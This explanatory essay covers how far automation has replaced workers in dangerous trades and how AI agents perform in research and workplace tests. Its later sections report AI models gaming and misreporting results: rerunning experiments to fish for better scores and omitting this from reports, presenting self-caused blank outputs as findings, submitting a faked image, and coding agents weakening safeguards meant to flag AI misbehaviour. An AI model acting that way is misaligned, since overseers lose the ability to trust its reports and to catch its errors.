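Surgeons could test a robot's safety far more quickly than airlines could test a lone pilot. If ordinary keyhole gallbladder surgery injures the bile duct in 2 of every 1,000 patients, a trial would need about 11,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a robot that doubles the rate. American surgeons remove some 750,000 gallbladders a year, so they treat enough patients for both groups in less than two weeks. Such a trial would be expensive but possible, whereas the comparable number of flights would take decades.

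Getting that far is harder, because early patients would take the risk before anyone had the evidence. Laboratory scores are a poor guide to that risk. When Yee and colleagues compared versions of their software, those that predicted the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately tended to behave more dangerously in simulation. As they let more of the network adapt, the prediction error fell, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained against its entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent. A developer who retrains a system after each batch of new recordings could make it worse without noticing, and regulators would have to decide how much testing each version needs.

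A patient can agree to such a risk only after someone has explained it. In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a ROBODOC patient's lawsuit and held that a surgeon who uses a new method must tell the patient that it may carry risks nobody knows about yet. The patient still lost, because the surgeon had warned of the nerve damage that followed. A learned system would have more unknown risks, since even its developers may not be able to predict which unusual anatomy will cause it to make errors.

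If a surgeon-controlled robot injures someone, the courts can look at the surgeon's decisions, the hospital's training and the maker's warnings. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had a duty to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought it. The patient had suffered serious complications in the surgeon's first unsupervised operation with the robot. A robot that chooses its own cuts shifts more responsibility to the maker, which may make companies reluctant to remove the surgeon even if the machine performs well. Keeping a surgeon in charge gives the courts someone to hold responsible, and Krieger says a surgeon will always be in charge.

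The supervising surgeon would lose practice at the task they might suddenly have to take over, like the operators in Bainbridge's control rooms. One controller can watch 25 haul trucks, but one surgeon could hardly watch several operations at once, because an artery can bleed badly within seconds. If the surgeon has to watch throughout, automation saves them effort but little time.

Supporters of automation reply that the present standard of surgery varies widely between surgeons. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) had experts rate videos of 20 surgeons doing the same weight-loss operation, without telling the experts who was operating. Complications followed 14.5 per cent of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, against 5.2 per cent for the highest-rated quarter. Krieger adds that a surgeon may be tired late in the day. A machine that performed steadily at the level of a good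 surgeon could spare many patients from harm, and requiring it to match the best surgeons would delay that benefit.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because nobody has yet tested whether a robot narrows the gap between good and weak surgeons. That gap may be widest in difficult cases, which the gallbladder recordings left out. The spread of surgeon-controlled robots did not obviously narrow it in gallbladder surgery, if the higher rate of bile duct injuries is real. A machine as good as the average surgeon would help the patients of weaker surgeons and harm those of stronger ones, so the benefit would depend on where hospitals used it. The case for it is strongest in places with too few surgeons, but as long as the robot may stop halfway, they still need someone on site who can finish the operation by hand.

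## How often the last worker leaves: occupation counts and comparison cases

Diving, mining, flying and surgery are familiar examples of unfinished automation because people still do part of the work, so they cannot show how often automation stalls. If machines had completely taken over 90 of 100 dangerous trades, hardly anyone would still discuss those 90, and a researcher who studied the other ten would find a stall every time. To avoid this selection bias, a study of how often the last worker leaves must start from a list of occupations compiled before anyone knew the outcome.

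### One occupation in 271

The 1950 US census provides such a list, and Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced its 271 occupations to 2010. Some had disappeared because demand fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because new technology made them obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* counts 32 occupations lost to falling demand, five to obsolescence and one to automation.

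Elevator operators stopped the car level with the floor, worked the doors and took passengers where they asked to go. According to Fox News, the automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans needed another five decades to feel comfortable in one. Automatic levelling and door locks took over the skilled part of the job, and passengers took over the rest by pressing a button. Bessen classes airline ticket kiosks as self-service rather than automation, and by that standard even the one clear case is partly a transfer of work to customers.

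Bessen attributes the low count to machines usually taking over only some of an occupation's tasks, which can even increase employment. In the 19th century, machines eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed for a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that the number of weavers rose. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew after 2000. The number of US tellers has since fallen by roughly a third, which shows that an occupation that looks safe in one count can shrink quickly before the next.

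*False alarmism* (2017), which argues that advanced economies have too little job turnover, covers a longer period, from 1850 to 2015. Its researchers judged, for each occupation and decade, whether technology had probably caused the change. Bessen's count also depends on such judgments. Classing the five obsolete occupations as automated, because a machine ended up doing the work, would raise the total from one to six, still only 2 per cent of the list.

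### What a census category hides

The width of the categories matters more. None of the four hazardous trades had its own category in 1950. The census counted pilots with navigators, surgeons with physicians, and coal cutters with other mine workers, and it had no category for divers. Airlines could therefore stop using navigators without changing Bessen's list. Even if every surgeon had retired, their category would have remained because it included physicians. Bessen did follow occupations that officials later renamed or merged, but this cannot detect the loss of a job that never had its own category. Airlines stopped hiring flight engineers decades ago, but an official US category is still called "airline pilots, copilots, and flight engineers".

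A job can also disappear from one place after another while the occupation remains in national counts. The Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* describes how dials and mechanical switches let American telephone customers place their own calls. By 1940, 60 per cent of the exchanges in the AT&T system had converted. Each conversion eliminated most of an exchange's entry-level jobs, but the census was still counting telephone operators decades later.

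Counting by occupation therefore makes complete automation look rarer than it is. For jobs narrower than a census category, the rate is at least one in 271, but nobody has compiled a comparable list of specialties or work sites. Individual cases can show how people came to leave some kinds of work and what was different where they stayed, though they cannot establish the rate.

### Welding, painting and driving trains

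In spot welding, two copper electrodes squeeze sheets of steel together, and an electric current fuses them at that point. A car body needs several thousand of these welds. Workers used to swing heavy welding guns into place for each one, amid sparks and fumes. General Motors installed robots for the job at its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, around 1969, and robots now make nearly all the spot welds in a modern car factory. The early robots could work without vision because the line clamped every body in the same position.

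Paint spraying seems to need more feel for the work. The Norwegian firm Trallfa, which made wheelbarrows and struggled to find people to paint them, built a spraying robot in the late 1960s. A skilled painter guided its arm through the job once, and the machine recorded and repeated the movements. Nobody had to put the painter's tacit knowledge into words, but the method worked only because all wheelbarrows of a given model were the same. Car makers later bought spraying robots too. They saved on heating as well as wages, because a booth with only robots in it can recirculate most of its air instead of needing the constant flow of fresh, heated air that people require.

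Welders and sprayers have largely gone from car factories, but they were only two of the kinds of car worker counted in a census. The factories still employ many people to sand out paint defects, maintain the robots, and fit wiring, seats and trim.

The French city of Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. By March 2018, the international public transport association UITP counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities. A tunnel already keeps cars and most people off the track, and many of these lines also have platform doors that open only when a train has stopped. Operators can also convert old lines. Line 1 in Paris opened in 1900, and its last driver left at the end of 2012, after engineers added platform doors and new trains while the line stayed in service.

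Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since the line opened in 1968, but an operator still sits in the cab, closes the doors and starts the train. To remove the operator, London would have to pay for platform doors and other changes, and the unions object. Other cities have automated these tasks, so technical limits cannot explain why the Victoria line has kept its operators for more than half a century.

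### Taxis without drivers

For years, driverless cars looked like a case of stalled automation. Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* lists some of the missed dates. In 2015 an executive of the Chinese company Baidu expected to sell driverless cars by 2020. In 2016 Lyft's president wrote that most of its rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. The Conversation's *We were told we’d be riding in self-driving cars by now* appeared when Cruise, owned by General Motors, had 100 robotaxis in San Francisco and planned 5,000. It never reached that number. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

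Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and now operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It has about 4,000 cars and gives more than half a million paid rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in Texas and Florida. Anyone who cited taxi driving in 2022 as work that machines could not fully take over would have been wrong within a few years. But the occupation has not disappeared. Lyft alone provided about 16 million rides a week in 2024, roughly thirty times Waymo's current number.

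Driverless taxis differ from welding and metros because nobody rebuilt the streets for them. Instead, the cars improved, although Waymo also limits the task by choosing where they go. In 2026 it kept them off freeways for more than two months (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Some of the driver's work has moved to remote assistants, who answer questions that the car sends in unclear situations, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not steer, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time staff. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), while a team in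 the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to answer. Hubbard has since used Californian data to count 161,824 remote-assistance stops for Waymo in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every 100 rides or one for every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. If it does not fall, Waymo will need more assistance as its fleet grows, even though each assistant looks after many cars.

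Remote advice can also cause errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Drivers also did things that nobody had listed as part of driving. *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (The Star, 2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the car door. A human driver would have turned round and woken him. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) attributes some of the filth in the cars to the absence of a driver to deter bad behaviour. Depot staff clean it up and plug the cars in to charge. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), an anonymous contractor describes this work at San Francisco depots. Reist's outlet is openly hostile to Waymo, but the work is not in dispute. Without knowing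 how many people do it, nobody can say how much labour a driverless ride saves.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's service is profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. Those losses include the cost of rapid expansion, so they do not show what an established service would cost to run.

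### Containers and melted fuel

In 1993 a terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless vehicles to carry containers between the quayside cranes and the storage yard. More than thirty years later, workers called lashers still fasten the containers to the ships. They brace the stacks on deck with long steel rods, which they hook into the containers' corners and tighten by hand. They work in narrow gaps between the stacks, often high above the quay, and must undo the lashings before the ship can unload. In October 2025 a strike by Rotterdam's lashers held up container ships for several days, although much of the equipment on shore needs no driver.

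Lashing is awkward for a robot, but shipbuilders know how to avoid it. Below deck, containers slide into vertical steel guides and need no rods. A few ships built since about 1990 have guides above deck as well. Most shipowners have not adopted the design, which makes a ship more expensive and less flexible. The terminal employs or hires the lashers but cannot redesign the ships that call there, and a shipowner who paid for the guides would receive only part of the saving. Shipowners widely adopted a cheaper change, corner locks that close when the crane sets a container down. These ended most of the climbing on top of stacks, but stacks on deck still need rods.

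At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, neither people nor machines can yet clear the melted fuel, the central task of the cleanup. Three reactors melted down in March 2011, leaving an estimated 880 tonnes of fuel mixed with metal and concrete. Radiation near the fuel is too strong for anyone to work there, and it damages electronics. Several robots sent in to inspect it got stuck or failed. In November 2024, operators in a distant control room used a telescopic device to bring out the first sample, which weighed less than a gram.

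Even for that task, workers in protective suits, who could stay only briefly, had to go near the reactor to connect the pipes that pushed the device into place. The first attempt, in August, stopped because workers had lined up the pipes in the wrong order. In July 2025 the plant's owner, TEPCO, postponed full-scale removal of the fuel until 2037 at the earliest.

The cleanup at Three Mile Island, the American plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, shows how much the surroundings matter. The fuel stayed inside a vessel that could be filled with water, which blocks radiation. Between 1985 and 1990, workers on a shielded platform above the vessel removed nearly all the fuel with long-handled tools. At Fukushima, fuel melted through the vessels, and engineers have to remove it from a site that was not designed for that work.

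| Work | Did the machine improve? | Did anyone redesign the surroundings? | Did the task disappear or pass to others? | Who is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running elevators | Yes, with automatic levelling | Yes, with locked doors and push-buttons | Passengers choose the floor | Repairers |
| Spot welding cars | Yes | Yes, with clamps and a fixed line | No | Maintenance staff |
| Spraying cars | Yes | Yes, with booths for robots | No | People who repair defects |
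| Driving metros | Yes | Yes, often with platform doors | No | Control room and station staff |
| Driving taxis | Yes, greatly | Hardly | Freeway trips stopped for a time | Remote assistants, depot staff |
| Lashing containers | A little, with self-closing locks | Below deck, but on few decks | Only where ships have guides | Lashers |
| Removing fuel at Fukushima | Yes, but not enough | Little, because of the radiation | No | Remote operators and people who set up the machines |

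Automation removed workers most completely where one owner controlled both the machine and its surroundings. Remote hot taps on pipelines and driverless haul trucks also fit this pattern. Seven hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule, and driverless taxis are an exception. The taxis show that a good enough machine can work without changes to its surroundings, though it takes more years to develop and needs a permanent support staff.

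### How many stayed, at what pay and in what danger

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration has an unusually long data series on coal miners. The last column divides deaths in accidents by the number of miners.

| Year | US coal miners | Deaths in accidents | Deaths per 100,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 862,536 | 2,462 | 285 |
| 1950 | 483,239 | 643 | 133 |
| 1980 | 253,007 | 133 | 53 |
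| 2000 | 108,098 | 38 | 35 |
| 2020 | 63,612 | 5 | 8 |

The 2020 figure is unusually low, and recent years have more typically had about ten deaths. Mines produced about four-fifths as much coal in 2020 as in 1923 with 7 per cent of the workers. Miners still earn well above the average American wage. Machines explain only part of the fall in deaths and jobs. Much of the industry moved from underground mines to open pits, and Congress imposed far stricter safety rules in 1969. Accident figures also miss disease. In 2018 NIOSH researchers found black lung in about one in five long-serving miners in central Appalachia, the highest level in 25 years. Powerful machines are a likely cause, because in thin seams they cut a lot of rock along with the coal and fill the air with silica dust.

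The number of US airline pilots rose from about 70,000 in 2010 to about 100,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their median pay rose from $103,210 to $226,600, an increase of about half after inflation. Flying with a major airline also became very safe. US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, until January 2025, without a crash that killed dozens of people. The official death rate for pilots, around 30 per 100,000 a year, is among the highest of any occupation, but it greatly overstates the danger to airline pilots because the category includes people who fly crop-dusters and small charter aircraft.

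The data on divers are much poorer. The US Centers for Disease Control estimated that there were about 3,000 full-time commercial divers in the 1990s and that about five died each year, or roughly 170 per 100,000. Official employment surveys still found about 3,000 in the early 2020s, with median pay a little above $60,000, perhaps a third more than the median for all workers. The two counts used different methods, and most of these divers work in harbours and rivers rather than in saturation, so the similar totals are weak evidence that automation has stalled.

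Of the occupations compared here, surgeons show the least effect from machines. The Association of American Medical Colleges counted roughly 25,000 active general surgeons in both 2010 and 2021, while use of the da Vinci robot grew rapidly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish median wages above $239,200, so its data cannot show whether surgeons' pay rose.

Pay and employment can move in opposite directions after automation, depending on whether machines take a job's simpler or more expert tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, tested this by comparing job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 US occupations. They scored a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. Pay rose relative to other occupations and employment fell where the simpler tasks had disappeared, and the reverse happened where the more expert tasks had.

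Computers took over routine work from both bookkeepers and stock clerks. Bookkeepers mostly lost the simpler part of their job. Between 1980 and 2018 their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock clerks lost the more expert part of their job and were left with counting and shelving. Over the same period their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of bookkeepers may also have fallen because firms need only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it becomes.

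Pilots fit only half of this pattern, because their numbers rose along with their pay. Air travel grew, and a 2013 US rule raised the flying experience required of most new co-pilots to 1,500 hours. Automation may have contributed to the pay rise, but the series cannot separate its effect from those of demand, regulation and union contracts.

Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers. Driverless cars now compete with those drivers for passengers. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay. The complaint is plausible, but a union's account cannot show how much of the fall is due to Waymo.

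### Whether the workers want to leave

*The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) disputes the claim, often made in the case for removing people from dangerous work, that nobody wants these jobs. Riek, a roboticist, and Irani, a social scientist, accept that robots are well suited to clearing mines and cleaning up hazardous waste. But they argue that many jobs described as dirty or dull are bad because of low pay, poor equipment or a pace that someone else sets, which an employer could change without a robot. Research they cite found that oil rig workers, refuse collectors and gravediggers usually think well of their work. They conclude that the people who do a job are best placed to judge whether they want it changed or eliminated.

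Their paper openly argues on behalf of workers, and they chose their evidence to support that argument. Yet the objection has force in the hazardous trades, where most of the discussion has come from employers, engineers and regulators. Chris Lemons, the diver who lost consciousness on the North Sea bed in 2012, went back to diving within weeks. Workers also do not always welcome the machines meant to relieve them. Zócalo Public Square's *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder* quotes an American car worker of the 1950s who said that automation had meant only "unemployment and overwork".

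Asking the workers helps little unless they know the risks. Divers who had worked off Norway between 1965 and 1990 and suffered lasting injuries took the Norwegian state to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2013 the court found that Norway had failed to ensure they received essential information about decompression tables, which set how fast a diver may return to surface pressure. Companies had treated these tables as trade secrets, and some brought divers up faster than others.

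## What AI agents and robots have done in tests and trials

Robots that weld car bodies and computers that drive metro trains each do one kind of work, in surroundings that engineers prepared for them. A single AI agent can attempt thousands of different tasks, so researchers can test only a sample of them. Most tests cover digital work, where a trial needs no ship or operating theatre and a failed attempt usually harms nobody.

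### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives much of its research to coding agents, which write programs, run them and read the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents finished without human help 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

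Success varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run (the long computation in which a model learns) for problems, but on only 25 per cent of assignments to write the code that runs a finished model for its users. Agents do some tasks well, including monitoring, which Bainbridge's operators did badly.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the estimated success rates do not isolate improvements in the agents, because researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. An unchanged agent's success rate will rise as researchers learn which tasks suit it and fall as they assign harder ones.

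The value of a 46 per cent success rate depends on how long the results take to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, checks the result and redoes every failure from scratch. Delegating saves time only if the check takes less than 46 per cent of three hours, or about 83 minutes. At the 25 per cent rate for serving code, the limit is 45 minutes. People can often rescue a failing attempt with a hint, which makes delegation more worthwhile than this calculation implies. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September had needed at least one human intervention.

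OpenAI reports 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*). According to eWeek, most of this effort went into coding, running evaluations and fixing infrastructure, and only a small part went into high-level planning.

### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Agents do best at research when they can measure whether they are improving. The company Prime Intellect gave agents the code for training a small language model and asked them to reach a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. They started from a well-tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps and had to find every improvement themselves. Each attempt produced a score, so an agent could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several contests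 in which agents beat the human baseline.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new training method. The group gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each and no internet access. It compared their inventions with a technique that researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after an adjustment for its method making training much slower. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

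Both models overstated their success. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention the repeats in its report. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which removes much of the saving.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the published method, came closer but still did not match it. They therefore had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

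Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents a research task with no score. They chose two papers, by different groups of researchers, that were not yet public, and gave an agent the central question of each. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and its own computing time to write a paper. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper by the standards of a leading AI conference.

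The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The only such error was a fault in the software around the agent, and the organisers fixed it.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later did, but the agents added caveats to the text instead of changing the research.

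The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Two papers are a small sample. However, one reviewer had no part in choosing the agent's model or method, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. The remaining task in this kind of research was deciding what evidence would answer the question and when to start again.

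### Thousands of workplace tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 40 language models on over 3,000 tasks from a US government list of what each occupation does, including only tasks that a model could do at least partly in text. People with experience in the job rated the results from 1 to 9, in more than 17,000 evaluations. A 7 meant the work was minimally sufficient and a manager would accept it without edits.

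The study tested whether AI arrives like a crashing wave, failing at a kind of task until it suddenly succeeds, or like a rising tide, improving at everything together. The answer depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When tasks were ten times as long, the chance of success fell only from 60 to about 52 per cent. The same calculation on data from the evaluation group METR, which uses mainly software tasks, gives a fall from 60 to about 34 per cent. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate of leading models rose from about 50 per cent in mid-2024 to about 65 per cent by the third quarter of 2025.

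Workers would therefore see the machines improve for some time before the machines could replace them. But if firms adopt machines in bundles, adoption may be uneven even when the machines improve steadily.

AI's success rate depended heavily on the quality required. By the study's fitted curves, which combine old and new models, AI reached the minimum standard on about 59 per cent of four-hour tasks, average quality on about 48 per cent and superior quality on about 25 per cent. An employer who wants work as good as a good employee's would therefore see a much higher failure rate than the headline figure implies.

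These tasks were also easier than the same work in an office, because the test supplied all the necessary information. An employee often has to find the right file, ask a colleague what a customer meant, or notice that the instructions are out of date. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out most work of this kind.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index includes some of what that study left out. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The projects include building designs, animations, audio and data analysis, and the median one took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

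When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent by July 2026, about twice the score of the next best model. US export controls stopped the evaluation after 218 projects, but even if Fable 5 had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6 per cent. Part of the improvement came from a second agent that examined the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

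An increase from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in under nine months is fast, and newer models have appeared since. But the best agent in July would have failed to satisfy more than four clients in five. Longer projects were not consistently harder for the agents, which fits Mertens and colleagues' finding that a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

Epoch AI also tested models on its own employees' work, including planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff, but Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise in November with six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's general index. None met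 the employee standard.

A score of 65 per cent does not mean that AI has automated 65 per cent of the job, since the remaining standards may be the hardest. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more generally that test scores can rank models but not show how far apart they are. An improvement from 65 to 75 per cent could matter little, while one from 95 to 100 could determine whether the employer still needs a person.

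Fable 5.1 could usually draw an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch had already removed that task from its test and partly automated it in daily work.

### What a success rate hides

A success rate counts failures but does not describe them. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs could not return one. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models it was testing. This failure is more harmful than a crash, which everyone can see, because a reader who saw only the report would have been misled.

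Other failures occur because the machine lacks information it needs. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent's changes to a program are good enough for the program's maintainers to accept, and gives no credit for work that fails an essential requirement. The best model scored 45.5 per cent. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, finds that models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Divers who dismantle offshore structures without reliable drawings also lack information they need.

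A count of completed tasks can also omit damage done along the way. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes.

Human judges for the Remote Labor Index would be expensive to use every day, so its makers tried AI judges instead. 新智元 reports that the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, though they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. Checking such work takes much the same skill with specialist software as doing it, so AI judges share the weaknesses of the AI agents they judge.

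People therefore still catch most of these failures. As agents improve, their errors become rarer and harder to spot, so checking becomes like the vigilance tasks that people perform poorly.

### Mathematics, physics and judgment

Despite these results, machines may not lack judgment, one of the human strengths on the Fitts list, and people may not keep their advantage in it. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to improvise by putting the player into unfamiliar games without instructions. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on that test and 97.6 per cent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

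AI has also done work that is not routine, solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a 2002 statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contained a completely new construction.

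The same month OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or advanced 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt. Its success rate was about 9 per cent, lower than Fable 5's on freelance projects. That is an impressive result in mathematics, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and other people can check a proof without trusting its author. The Xena Project, a group that writes computer-checkable mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proofs that a computer could verify. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication over a sign error. A machine with the same success rate at hot taps on a live gas pipeline would be useless.

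Results in physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. The model answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, but the errors were in the human solutions. With only 50 problems, its true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to nearly 100 per cent.

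The physicists had already done part of the work by stating a precise question with a definite answer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and failed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up most clearly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results and models can be trained using those checks. It warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

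So what AI can do depends less on whether the work is routine or requires judgment than on whether it is easy to check. This limit can also change. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found many of the real faults in the papers, and developers could use such reviewers to train better AI researchers. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the reviewers saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

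### Robots on a production line

Checking physical work means looking at the object, and a failed attempt can break it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success. The trial was a proof of concept using real parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in a working factory.

At a 96 per cent success rate, a robot handling 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift would fail about 40 times, or once every 12 minutes. Half of all runs would contain a failure by the seventeenth item. If the robot packed kits of 20 parts, only 44 per cent of the kits would be entirely right, because the success rates for each part multiply, as in O-ring production. The table shows what happens as the robot improves, assuming that failures are independent.

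| Success per item | Failures expected in 1,000 items | Chance of a shift without a failure | Items in a row without failure needed to show this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40 | Practically none | 75 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 in 23,000 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 3 million |

The last column uses the standard 95 per cent confidence level. One robot could demonstrate 99.9 per cent reliability in three faultless shifts, but 99.9999 per cent would take 3,000 such shifts, or more than eight years at one shift a day.

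A factory may not need such reliability. If a worker takes two minutes to fix each failure, forty failures would take up 80 minutes of a shift. One person could in principle look after six robots, or fewer in practice because two robots will sometimes fail at once. Waymo's remote assistants divide their attention among many cars in the same way. But a car that asks for help has detected a problem. If a robot puts the wrong part in a box and carries on, somebody has to find the mistake later, perhaps when the car the part was meant for is half built, and forty such unreported failures could stop the line.

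General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a model that OpenAI did not build mainly to control robots, but simulated objects slip, bend and jam in simpler ways than real ones. Evaluators have also begun to test language models on real hardware, and Linford reports that one group had GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm.

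The hardest manual work for a robot is contact-rich manipulation, such as plugging in a connector or starting a nut on a thread, where success depends on the forces between touching objects. Once the parts meet, the hand hides them from the camera, and a millimetre's error can jam the joint or strip the thread. The diver who feels a bolt begin to bind is doing this kind of work.

Robots can learn individual tasks of this kind very well. Luo, Xu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2024 that robot arms had learned to push memory modules into circuit boards and fit a timing belt. The arms practised on real equipment while a person stepped in to correct them, and after one to two and a half hours per task they succeeded almost every time. This is evidence against the claim that machines can never do work that depends on touch. But the arms learned each task separately,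 at a fixed workstation, with as many attempts as they needed, which is possible in a factory but not at a damaged manifold at 137 metres.

### Handing over sign-off in Utah

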